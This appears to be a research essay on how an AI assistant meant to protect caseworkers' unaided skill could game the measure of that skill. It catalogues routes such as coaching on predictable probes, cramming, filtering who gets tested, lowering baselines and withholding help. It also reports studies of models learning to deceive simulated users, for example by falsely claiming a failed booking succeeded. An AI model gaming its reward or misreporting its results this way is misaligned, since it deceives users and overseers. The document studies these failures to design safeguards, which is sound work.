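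Tutoring rewards penalize an assistant for stating the answer, which makes no sense for much of a caseworker's day, when a household is waiting and she needs the answer. The reward must therefore count the quality of the assisted decision separately and test her simulated skill on other files, presented raw, after a delay and without the earlier conversations. Telling her the answer to today's file then lowers the assistant's score on that test only if it leaves her less able to decide the next one.

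The main bottleneck would be collecting data on how real caseworkers decide alone. Yang and colleagues used about 1,000 training records for each chess player, 153 for each mathematics student and 73 for each writer. At twenty unaided probes a month, a caseworker would produce 153 records in under eight months but need more than four years to produce 1,000. Logs of assisted work can't replace these probes, because they don't show what the caseworker would have decided alone.

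Before using such a simulator as a reward, a developer should check whether it predicts the results of a randomized trial that was not used to build it. The trial could randomly assign 10,000 caseworkers in equal numbers to five assistants, then give each caseworker one unaided probe after some months. This would allow ten comparisons between assistants, each able to detect a difference of about 3.5 points. The developer would simulate the caseworkers over the same months with the same five assistants and check whether the differences between assistants have the same order and roughly the same size.

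## How an assistant could raise the measure without protecting the skill

A trial of five assistants can show whether a measure ranks those five correctly. Training on the measure then produces a sixth assistant by selecting for behavior that scores well, and the measure may fail for that one even if it worked for the others.

Gaming the measure means raising $M$ by a route that leaves $C$ unchanged or lowers it. Suppose training changes the assistant from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, and we compare similar people who have spent the same period with each. The change games the measure if

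$$M(\pi') > M(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad C(\pi') \le C(\pi)$$

When an assistant games the measure, the measure $M$ rises but people's actual skill $C$ does not, so the error $e = M - C$ grows by at least as much as $M$ does. If $M$ rises by ten points and $C$ by four, people are better off and the change isn't gaming, but six of the ten points don't reflect any gain in skill. The clearest case of gaming so far is the tutor that gave away the solution in 89.5% of its dialogues, because the simulated student's own competence could not change.

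An assistant can exploit a fixed measure by concentrating on whatever the tests and scoring reward. It can also degrade the measuring process, for instance by changing who takes the test. A better test remedies the first problem but may not help with the second, because the assistant influences the data that any test would collect.

### Coaching on predictable files

Suppose 40% of the caseworker's unaided probes concern a few standard rules, but these rules decide only 5% of real files. This could happen even if the probes were chosen carefully, because files on which two reviewers readily agree are likely to be the standard ones. At the start of the year, she is right on 80% of the probes about standard rules and 80% of the others.

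With the assistant that gives finished answers, she would end the year at 70% on both kinds. Now suppose training finds a variant that also drills her on the standard rules. The drills take time she would have spent thinking about other files, so she ends the year at 100% on the predictable files and 65% on the rest. Then

$$M = 0.40 \times 100\% + 0.60 \times 65\% = 79\%$$
$$C = 0.05 \times 100\% + 0.95 \times 65\% \approx 67\%$$

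| | Asks for her view first | Finished answers | Finished answers and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the assistant | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Measured competence, $M$ | 80% | 70% | 79% |
| Real competence, $C$ | 80% | 70% | 67% |
| Total computed from $M$ ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| Total computed from $C$ ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.25 |

Adding the coaching to finished answers raises $M$ by nine points and lowers $C$ by three. Training would select this variant over the other two, although it leaves people the least competent.

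The error is the difference between the two shares of predictable files multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of file, here $0.35 \times 35$, or about 12 points. At the start of the year she was equally accurate on both kinds, so the error was zero and a validation study done then would have found nothing wrong with the probes. This problem is well known in research on school testing. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, credit earlier work by Koretz and Hamilton with showing that evidence gathered when a test has low stakes can't justify using the test to hold people accountable.

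The assistant can find out what is on the probes without seeing them, because a caseworker may ask it about a file she has just decided alone. Even if no caseworker does this, training makes any behavior that high scores tend to follow more common, and that would include drills on the standard rules.

In this case the developer can score the two kinds of file separately and weight them by their real shares, which gives 67% again. But that requires knowing which files are predictable. Further training may lead the assistant to a group that nobody has labelled, such as files short enough for reviewers to check quickly.

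### From Goodhart's law to a theory of reward hacking

This worry is older than AI assistants. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control, and the psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators. Manheim and Garrabrant later separated several causes. One is luck. If ten assistants are equally good and each one's average score has a standard error of 0.4 points, the highest scorer will appear about 0.6 points better than it is. A relationship between a measure and a skill can also fail outside the range where it was observed. And a sign of skill can increase without the skill if the sign doesn't cause the skill.

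Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in AI training. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. If training can produce any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a stand-in that ranks policies differently from the true reward is always hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often each action occurs in each situation. When two non-constant rewards have weights that rank policies differently, some change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other.

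Imperfect but unhackable stand-ins exist when the developer chooses from a finite set of policies. A measure could therefore be safe for choosing among five finished assistants but unsafe as a training reward. However, the theorem doesn't show that training will produce the harmful shift. $C$ also depends on months of history, so it may not be a sum of this kind.

A later definition, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), compares the trained policy with an existing one, called the reference policy. A stand-in must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. If today's assistant is the reference policy, hacking would mean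 that an assistant trained to maximize the stand-in leaves people less competent than today's does.

Gao and others showed in 2023 that the problem arises in practice. When they trained language models against a learned reward model, its scores kept rising while an independent measure of quality declined. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reproduces the pattern with five possible outputs, of which a rare bad one has the highest score. As a program draws more samples and returns the best-scoring one, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10. When a common bad output has the top score instead, quality falls from the beginning, so a developer can't count on a safe early stretch of training.

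### Effort moves to what the measure covers

Economists had already explained why effort shifts in this way. In Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 multitask model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure some better than others. If pay depends on the measurements, the worker puts more effort into the tasks that are easy to measure and less into the others.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI. An assistant divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Quality $i$ is worth $w_i$ to the developer and earns a reward $r_i$ if the evaluation covers it. If the score drives a share $\gamma$ of the assistant's behavior, the assistant acts as if the quality were worth

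$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \gamma r_i + (1-\gamma) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\gamma) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the caseworker needs practice in judging rules, which the probes test, and in noticing which rule applies, which the probes don't test. Practice in each is worth 1, the reward is 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The assistant then acts as if judging were worth 1 and noticing 0.5. If the benefit of practice grows with the square root of the effort, the assistant puts 80% of its effort into judging and 20% into noticing, when an even split would be best.

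Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, the assistant never puts more effort than is ideal into an unmeasured quality, and the overall result is worse than ideal. This is not gaming as defined above. An assistant that used to teach neither skill and now splits its effort 80 to 20 between them has made people more competent, even though an even split would have done more.

The paper's second proposition concerns assistants that use many tools. Combinations of tools create new ways to go wrong, and the number of these grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. It follows from the paper's assumptions that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities the evaluation covers falls toward zero. The paper also claims that the distortion must therefore keep growing, but its proof relies on the first proposition, which doesn't establish this. For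 example, with ten equally valuable qualities and the numbers above, the loss falls from about 6% to 3.5% when the evaluation covers one quality instead of three.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, an assistant will begin to spend effort on degrading the evaluation, and that a more capable assistant could then leave its developer worse off. Both conjectures need an additional assumption about how evaluation weakens as capability grows, and their proofs are incomplete.

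### What happened to school test scores

American schools provide the best evidence of how people respond when a lot depends on a test, because independent tests cover the same students. The main one is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which samples students in each state and has no consequences for their schools.

| Scores compared | Change on the state's own test | Change on NAEP |
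|---|---|---|
| Texas, fourth-grade reading, 1994–98 | +0.31 to +0.49 standard deviations | +0.13 to +0.15 |
| Kentucky, fourth-grade reading, 1992–94 | Rose sharply | Fell slightly |
| All states with usable data, average two-year change, 2009–24 | +0.046 standard deviations | −0.005 |

The Texas figures come from *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), and the Kentucky comparison comes from Daniel Koretz's interview with Education Week (2008). The averages across states come from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) and leave out the pandemic years between 2019 and 2022. Some of the progress was real. Texas fourth graders' NAEP mathematics scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations in four years, well above the national gain, but their scores on the state's own test rose much more.

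A faster rise on a state's own test than on NAEP doesn't prove that the state scores are inflated, because the two tests cover somewhat different material and schools teach what the state requires. Reardon and colleagues therefore describe the gap without assigning it a cause. They estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between true changes on the two kinds of test. States that improved more on their own tests usually improved more on NAEP too, so an inflated measure can still be quite informative.

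Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, looked for inflation more directly. A large urban district had replaced its old test in 1987, and in 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third graders in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83 in mathematics, on a scale where 0.1 is about one month of school, down from 4.25 in 1986, the last year the old test counted. On the new test, scores had risen from about 3.7 to 4.3. The students seem to have been well prepared for whichever test the district was using.

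Neither low effort on a test that no longer counted nor memorized answers can explain much of the gap. The researchers gave other students a parallel form of the current test, with different questions of the same type, and the scores nearly matched the official ones. Another group took a test of the same content in other formats, including open-ended questions. After an adjustment for the test's difficulty, these students scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 lower in reading than on the district's test.

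The parallel form shows that new probes for the caseworker may not detect coaching if they follow the old pattern. A check on the probes should therefore test the same rules in another form, such as a recorded phone call with a client instead of a completed application. But the check gradually stops working once its results begin to influence which assistant the developer keeps. Wahi points out that even an overall score gives the optimizer information if it repeatedly affects which versions are kept.

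Teachers' own accounts are consistent with this. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), the teachers surveyed credited their schools' initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge. *Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]* mainly blames cheating by educators rather than coaching, and calls the evidence for coaching thin because it rests largely on one unnamed district and unnamed tests. The later comparisons with NAEP answer part of this objection, since *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* reports considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. However, comparing two averages can't separate coaching from cheating, and the remedies differ, since a broader test discourages coaching but doesn't stop a teacher from correcting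 students' answer sheets.

### Cramming, and choosing who takes the test

An assistant could also refresh the caseworker's memory shortly before a probe. If it drills her on a rule one afternoon and the memory has a half-life of three days, she retains 79% of it the next morning. For a rule she learned by using it, with a half-life of 60 days, she would retain 99%. After a month, she would retain 0.1% of the drilled rule and 71% of the rule she learned through use. A test on the next working day would hardly distinguish the two, but an outage a month after the drill would.

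Scheduling the tests at random helps, because the assistant then can't time its drills to them. It might respond by drilling her every afternoon. That would no longer be gaming under our definition, since she would be just as well prepared on the first morning of a real outage, but she would still be helpless if the employer withdrew the product. To detect this, the developer can add probes on rules that haven't come up for a month. But those rules are rare ones, so the probes measure little of her skill on ordinary files.

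Schools have also influenced who gets tested. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, Figlio studied 41,803 incidents in Florida in which schools suspended two students. Even outside the testing period, schools punished the lower-performing student more harshly on average, but the difference grew substantially during the testing period, and only in the tested grades. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) found that after testing began, schools became more likely to reclassify low-income and low-performing students as disabled, which removed their scores from the school's average.

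An assistant might raise the average score by encouraging struggling caseworkers to postpone a probe, or by annoying them until they stop using the assistant. Suppose 10% of caseworkers score 53% alone and the others 83%, for an average of 80%. If half of the weaker group drops out, the average rises to 81.4% without any change in anyone's skill. With one probe from each of 10,000 people, the standard error is only 0.4 points, so the false gain would look like solid evidence of improved skill.

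The developer should therefore fix the list of people at the start and report everyone who is missing. In this example, the true average lies between 77.4%, if all the missing people would have failed, and 82.4%, if all would have passed. That range is too wide to detect small effects. Counting every missing probe as a failure would remove the incentive to lose weak users, but it would also penalize an assistant whose users changed jobs for unrelated reasons.

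### Misleading an estimate of unaided skill

A reward for improvement depends on the starting score, so an assistant can increase the reward by lowering that score. If the assistant tells the caseworker that the first test is a formality, she may rush it and score 70% instead of 80%. A score of 75% at the end of the year then counts as a gain of five points, although she has actually lost five. The gap between assisted and unaided performance, which guides Proximal State Nudging, would have the same flaw if it were used as a long-run reward.

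One protection is to test people before they first use the assistant. A better one is a randomized comparison of final scores, which doesn't require a baseline. Both work best with people who are new to the assistant. Once most caseworkers use it, the people new to it will mostly be trainees, and their results may not apply to experienced staff.

When $M$ is estimated statistically, an assistant can also raise it without any bad conduct. The formula in the section on counterfactual estimates infers a caseworker's competence from her accuracy when the assistant is right and when it is wrong, and it assumes that she copies the assistant equally often in both cases. The formula works for the caseworker who is right on 60% of files alone and copies the assistant on 89%. But if the assistant learns to warn her when it is unsure, she might copy only half of its wrong answers. Her accuracy on the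 files it gets wrong would then rise from 7% to 30%, and the formula would put her competence at 87% instead of 60%.

The warnings are useful, raising her assisted accuracy from 92% to about 93%. But $M$ has risen by 27 points even though her own skill has not changed. An assistant trained on this estimate would receive a large reward without having protected her skill.

A random sample of files that people handle without the assistant would reveal the error. The developer would have to draw a new sample whenever the assistant's behavior changed, because the old calibration is based on how people responded to the old assistant. Training may change that behavior many times before people have completed enough unaided files for a new sample.

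### Making the logs look better

Caseworkers who explain their thinking to the assistant may score better when they work without it, but an earlier example showed that making everyone explain would raise a log-based estimate even if it taught them nothing. An assistant could go further and write the explanation for them. It might end each answer with a sentence for the caseworker to send back, such as "I think she qualifies because her medical costs exceed the limit," which a classifier would count as the caseworker's reasoning.

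Wahi reports a similar failure in a production system in which a language model judged another model's work. After a change to the prompt, the judge accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

A classifier could ignore text that the assistant supplied, and a panel of different classifiers would make it harder to exploit the quirks of one. But several language models may share a bias toward familiar phrases. Over a year the caseworker might pick up the phrases herself, and then nobody could tell from the log whether she understood them.

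The opposite strategy is to give less help. If the log proxy counts requests for answers, an assistant can reduce those requests by being slow or vague. Suppose it stops answering on a quarter of files, and the caseworker decides those alone. Her overall accuracy drops from 92% to about 89%. If the log-based estimate of her competence rises by ten points, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ the objective gains five points from the estimate and loses three from accuracy, so it rewards the assistant for withholding help.

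Counting assisted quality in the objective limits this, because the assistant's total score would fall if the estimate rose by less than six points. However, the caseworker may open another chatbot when hers stops answering. Her decisions then stay accurate, the log shows few requests for help, and the developer sees an improvement in both terms. Random tests without any chatbot would show how well she decides on her own, provided somebody can make sure she doesn't use one.

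### Models trained on users' reactions

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the best experimental evidence that a language model can learn to influence the people who score it. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, talk with simulated users who gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. They then retrained the model on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

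In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful habit and rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. Both behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character and behaved normally with everyone else. An assistant that treated a few caseworkers differently would be hard to detect from their average competence. If 2% of caseworkers lost 20 points of competence, the average would fall by 0.4 points, which is the standard error of the average with 10,000 people.

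Countermeasures helped in some settings and backfired in others. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Adding standard safety training barely changed the model's harmful behavior with vulnerable users but improved its scores on public safety tests.

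Williams and colleagues designed these users to be easy to influence and tested no real people. They cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. Both experiments concern ratings of a conversation or an answer. Nobody has trained an assistant on people's later unaided scores and checked how the assistant raised them.

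### Observed and inferred routes

| Route | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Giving away the tested answer | Observed in AI tutors with simulated students |
| Coaching on likely questions | Strong evidence from schools, inferred for assistants |
| Cramming before a test | Inferred |
| Influencing who takes the test | Observed in schools, inferred for assistants |
| Lowering the baseline | Inferred |
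| Exploiting errors in a scoring model | Observed in AI training, but not with estimates of people's skill |
| Prompting users to display favorable behavior | Inferred, though models have learned to influence simulated users' ratings |
| Withholding help to make users look independent | Inferred |

The reward for lowering a baseline would come months later, and current training methods may have difficulty connecting the two. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much beyond the level with one or two steps. A developer could still end up with an assistant that lowers baselines by comparing many finished versions and keeping the one whose users appear to improve most.

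None of these routes requires the assistant to intend anything. As Wahi explains, an optimizer can concentrate on a measure's errors just by keeping whatever scored well, without representing those errors. The assistant that warned the caseworker about its uncertain answers raised $M$ by being more honest. Teachers who spend extra time on tested material may likewise believe they are helping their students.

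The models that Williams and colleagues trained sometimes wrote out their reasoning before answering. In it, they nearly always justified harmful advice as serving the user's well-being, though in rare cases they openly stated a harmful motive. The researchers warn that this text may not reflect how a model reached its answer. A developer who finds no plan to cheat in an assistant's reasoning therefore can't conclude that its users' scores are genuine.

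## Using the measure as a reward, a limit or an audit

How much an assistant games $M$ depends partly on how the developer uses it. The objective in the first section adds it to the reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] + \lambda M(\pi)$$

The developer could instead set a floor $m$ and maximize the quality of assisted work without letting $M$ fall below it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(\pi) \ge m$$

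Or the developer could keep $M$ out of training, finish several versions $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, and use it only as an audit that rejects some of them:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{i \,:\, M(\pi_i) \ge m} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[Q]$$

### Reward and floor

Optimization pressure on $M$ is strongest when it is used as a reward, because every increase counts, however high the score already is. Good assisted work can also offset lost skill. Suppose the caseworker hands every file to a new version of the assistant, scores 96% with it, and falls to 69% alone. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the total is 1.305, slightly above the 1.30 for the assistant that asks for her view first and keeps her at 80% alone.

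Random errors in a reward average out if enough people supply scores. But a reward computed often enough for training has to come from logs or simulated people, and averaging doesn't remove the systematic errors in those sources.

A floor of 78% would rule out the version that leaves her at 69%. It puts no optimization pressure on $M$ while the score is comfortably above 78%, but it also gives the assistant no credit for raising her score to 88%. The pressure returns near the floor. Training algorithms commonly enforce such a limit by adding a penalty $\mu\,(m - M)$ for falling short and increasing $\mu$ until the shortfall disappears, so $M$ then acts as a reward with weight $\mu$. In the coaching example, the version with finished answers and drills passes the floor because its measured score is 79%, although its real score is 67%. It also beats the assistant that asks first, because its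 users score 92% with help instead of 90%.

Because the measured score is noisy, the developer should set the passing score above the 78% limit. To keep the chance of accepting a version whose users truly score below 78% to at most one in twenty, the passing score should be 78.7% if 10,000 people take one probe each, and 82.8% if 200 do. With 200 people, a version whose users truly score 80% would usually fail.

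The floor could apply to practice instead, requiring the caseworker to decide a minimum share of files herself. Counting files is easier than measuring skill, but nobody knows what the minimum should be. In the model by Huang and Vishnoi, keeping her at 80% requires her to decide 11% of files herself if the strength of decay is 0.1, and 71% if it is 2. The assistant could also meet the requirement by leaving her the trivial files.

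### Keeping the measure for an audit

The coached version would also pass an audit if it were among the finished versions, but training that doesn't use $M$ doesn't particularly favor producing it. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes this argument about a test for misaligned AI, using invented numbers. If 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of the others, a developer who discards models until one passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If the developer instead trains on the test, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, the chance probably stays near 10%.

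A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that neither approach always wins. In terms of assistants that protect or erode skill, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{protects} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{erodes} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{protects})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{erodes})} \times \frac{P(\text{protects})}{P(\text{erodes})}$$

Training on $M$ makes the test less informative, which lowers the first factor on the right, but it may also produce more assistants that protect skill, which raises the second. If training raised the share of such assistants from 10% to 60%, the result would be better than the audit's 50% even if the test became completely uninformative.

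Discarding versions is also slow. With the numbers above, only 18% of versions pass, so the developer needs between five and six on average. If each requires a six-month trial with real people, testing them one after another takes nearly three years. According to the reply, successive attempts also aren't independent, because the same people produce them with the same ideas, so each failure is a reason to expect more.

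If a developer has several measures, it seems sensible to train only on a weaker one, if any, such as the log proxy or the simulator, and save the unaided probes for the audit. Training may make the weaker measure unreliable, but the probes stay informative unless the same ways of gaming that measure also work on the probes.

### Repeated audits are also training

A developer who audits many versions and keeps the best is still optimizing $M$, only more slowly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. Some companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Luck inflates the highest of many noisy scores, especially in small trials. If a developer audited 27 equally good assistants with 200 caseworkers each, the winner would appear nearly six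 points better than it is.

Testing the winner again on new people and new files corrects for this luck, but not for a systematic error such as too many standard rules among the probes.

Reusing the same files is riskier, because the developer designs each version in light of the earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that revealing less about those results limits the risk. If developers learn only whether each version passed, $k$ audits can produce at most $2^k$ sequences of results. If the chance of a misleading result is $\beta$ for a version chosen in advance, it is at most $2^k \beta$ for a version chosen after $k$ audits. With $\beta = 0.1\%$, this bound is 3.2% after five audits, but after ten it exceeds 100% and no longer provides any guarantee.

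### Removing the incentive to influence people

Another approach is to try to remove any incentive for the assistant to change the person. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general method for this, and its argument has five premises.

1. An agent trained to maximize a reward has an incentive to control anything that lies on a causal path from its actions to the reward.

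2. Some of these things are "delicate", meaning that designers can't specify a good reward for them and deliberate interference can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example.

3. Designers can identify the delicate things, $Z$, and estimate how they would have developed if the agent had taken some default action $\bar a$.

4. If the designers compute the reward for an action $a$ as $U(a, Z_{\bar a})$, using those default values in place of the real ones, no path from action to reward runs through $Z$. The agent then gains nothing by controlling it.

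5. $Z$ is stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to harm it by accident.

If all five hold, the agent is safe with respect to $Z$. In a toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10 points. An agent trained by the new method takes the long way and earns 1 point, because its reward calculation treats the person as still standing on the path.

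The fifth premise failed in a simulation of content recommendation. The method slowed the drift in simulated users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift because the users grew more interested in whatever they were shown.

If a developer treats the caseworker's skill as delicate, the reward uses the skill she would have had with some default assistant, $C_{\bar\pi}$, and the competence term becomes $\lambda C_{\bar\pi}$. This term is the same whatever the assistant does, so it has no effect on training and gives the assistant no reason to manipulate or protect her skill. The fifth premise also fails, because skill can fade through disuse even when nobody intends it. In the running example, the assistant that gives finished answers lowers her skill by ten points purely as a side effect.

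In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) find a similar difficulty with preferences. They compare eight objectives for an AI system whose users' preferences change, partly because of the system. Each objective either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One objective, which they link to work by Farquhar and colleagues, judges the system by the preferences people would have developed without it. This does not reward helping people improve beyond their natural course. Another forbids any influence on how preferences develop, and in most of their examples the only optimal policy is then to do nothing. Yet some systems are meant to influence people, including the educational assistants that Carroll and colleagues mention and an assistant designed to protect skill.

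### Blocking the test route and leaving the skill route open

The assistant should therefore gain from raising $M$ through the caseworker's skill and gain nothing from raising it in other ways. Suppose the measured score depends on her skill $C$ and on the test conditions $E$, such as who takes the test, how hard they try and which files they recognize. The developer then wants

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] + \lambda\, M(C_\pi, E_{\bar\pi})$$

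where $C_\pi$ is her skill after a period with the assistant, and $E_{\bar\pi}$ stands for the test conditions under a default assistant.

The precautions in the previous section, such as random test days and a fixed list of people, remove several ways the assistant could affect $E$.

Coaching is harder to block because it works through the caseworker's memory. A drill on the standard rules helps her with some real files and also helps her recognize test files. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem showing that experiments can't isolate the effect along a chosen route if that route and a blocked one pass through the same variable before they separate. Her memory is such a variable, since nobody can let her remember the drill at work and forget it during the test. The developer could calculate the effect in a simulation, but would need a trustworthy model of how she learns.

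*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the research organization ARC, considers a related problem in which an AI can make sensors show a good outcome either by bringing it about or by tampering with the sensors. ARC has looked for training methods that use the difference between these mechanisms. Such methods might detect tampering with a caseworker's recorded score. Narrow drilling and good teaching are much harder to tell apart, because both work by changing what the caseworker remembers.

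### Which skills to protect

Even with a perfect measure, someone must choose the skills and set the weight. Outages alone rarely justify a large weight. If the assistant is down for 2% of files, overall accuracy is $0.98Q + 0.02C$, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.02. The assistant that asks first scores higher only when $\lambda$ is above 0.2, which would require an outage on more than one file in six. The caseworker's ability to catch the assistant's mistakes justifies little extra weight, because $Q$ already counts the mistakes she catches.

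A larger weight has to be justified by rarer or longer-term risks, such as the vendor withdrawing the product for months. The caseworker also benefits from having skills she can take to another job.

These reasons apply to some skills more than others. If a caseworker can relearn a form in an afternoon, there is little point in protecting her ability to fill it in. Learning to notice that an unusual household falls under an obscure rule may take years, and a household can lose its food money if she misses it. The developer knows little about these differences, so the agency, its caseworkers and people who represent the households should list the skills to protect. They may disagree, because the caseworkers have to do the practicing but most of the harm from errors falls on the households.

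### When someone wants to stop practicing

An experienced caseworker may say that she has calculated enough medical deductions and wants the assistant to do them from now on. People often give up skills when a good tool appears, and her time is limited. If the assistant keeps asking for her view anyway, it is treating a competent adult like a student.

However, the assistant may have helped to produce her wish, because after a year of receiving finished answers she may simply find working alone tedious. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize Alice's future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about health, leaving her content with a diet that would once have horrified her.

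Suppose the caseworker asks in January for an assistant that makes her think first, and in June for one that just answers. If the assistant always follows the January request, it will ignore even a legitimate change of mind. If training rewards it for satisfying whatever she wants at the time, it will be rewarded for making her want what is easy to provide. Carroll and colleagues suggest a cautious minimum, which is that a system must be at least as good as no system according to every preference the person might come to have. But the caseworker might prefer either assistant to none in both months, so this rule wouldn't choose between them.

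Her wish should probably prevail for skills whose loss would mainly affect her, as long as she can change her mind and training didn't reward the assistant for producing that wish. The office could ask her again after a week without the assistant. Where the loss would harm households, the agency can reasonably make the skill a condition of the job, as airports do for screeners. It should state that condition openly instead of having the assistant withhold answers without explanation.

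### Testing people who have not agreed

One argument for requiring the test is that employers already test many workers whose mistakes can hurt others, and few people object to testing pilots. Voluntary tests could also miss the people whose skill has declined most. But employers' tests check whether workers are safe, whereas this one would help a company train its product and may not benefit the workers who take it. Random assignment adds to the concern because it may give someone an assistant that erodes her skill.

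For these reasons, research that compares assistants should need consent, even if the agency requires ordinary competence tests. The developer can limit the resulting bias by asking for consent before assigning anyone to an assistant. People who refuse are then missing from both groups, so the comparison remains fair, although it describes only volunteers. But employees may feel unable to refuse a request from their manager, so someone outside the agency should ask, and the manager shouldn't learn who refused.

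Fan proposes safeguards for linking students' conversations to their test scores. Students could opt out without academic penalty, and researchers, not teachers, would control the data and keep it only for a limited time. Nobody could use the classifications for high-stakes decisions about individuals. Fan also wants researchers to monitor errors for multilingual students and students with disabilities, whose effort a classifier is most likely to misclassify. The same rules would suit caseworkers, who have more to fear than students because their income is at stake.

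### Keeping scores from the employer

Individual scores are too noisy for judging caseworkers, though managers would be tempted to use them that way. Suppose 100 caseworkers are equally skilled and each is right on 80% of files. If each takes twenty probes, about nine will score 65% or less by chance, and a manager might wrongly discipline them.

Giving each person only a few probes protects their privacy, because a few answers reveal little about anyone. The testers can also have a computer reverse each recorded result with a probability of one in four, so that no record proves a mistake. They can still estimate the average, but with one probe from each of 10,000 people, its standard error rises from 0.4 to about 0.95 percentage points.

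Office averages can also hurt the people tested. An agency could use a low average to argue for replacing staff with the assistant, or a high one to argue that staff can handle more files without it. Reporting results only by assistant version, combined across many offices, makes both arguments harder to support.

### An arrangement for the caseworker's office

Suppose the caseworker's office belongs to a state agency in which 1,200 caseworkers volunteer. The following arrangement uses $M$ only as an audit.

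1. The agency, staff representatives and advocates for households agree on which skills to protect and how much loss they will accept, here five points in six months.

2. The developer trains one version that gives finished answers and one that asks for the caseworker's view first. Neither training run uses $M$.

3. An outside research group obtains consent and randomly assigns 600 volunteers to each version for six months.

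4. Each volunteer then decides five closed files without help at the start of a shift. The comparison can reliably detect a difference of about three points.

5. The agency accepts the finished-answer version only if its users score less than 3.2 points below the others. This keeps the chance of accepting a true five-point loss to about one in twenty, while a version that does no worse almost always passes.

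6. The research group tells each caseworker her own results, gives the agency no individual scores and deletes the records after a fixed period.

7. The developer may submit at most three versions a year, and the research group publishes a pass or fail for every one. It publishes the actual scores only after it has retired the test files.

The last step is a compromise, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every score so that nobody can hide the bad ones, but a developer can also use detailed scores to work out what to optimize.

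The testing takes relatively little time. At twelve minutes a file, the volunteers spend 1,200 hours, and two reviewers need another 240 hours to prepare answers for 600 files. The larger drawback is lower assisted accuracy. If each caseworker decides ten files a day, 600 people decide about 750,000 in six months. Caseworkers using the assistant that asks first are two percentage points less accurate, so they make about 15,000 more wrong decisions. A version that asks first on only a tenth of files might cut that to 1,500, and would be a good candidate for the next audit.

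The other group may lose several points of skill, so the agency owes those people practice time afterward. Volunteers may also use other chatbots, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are. Six months may be too short to reveal a slow decline. The developer may also replace the underlying model in that time, and the result would then apply to an assistant that nobody uses anymore. The promise to keep scores from managers depends on a contract, which a future administration could try to rewrite.
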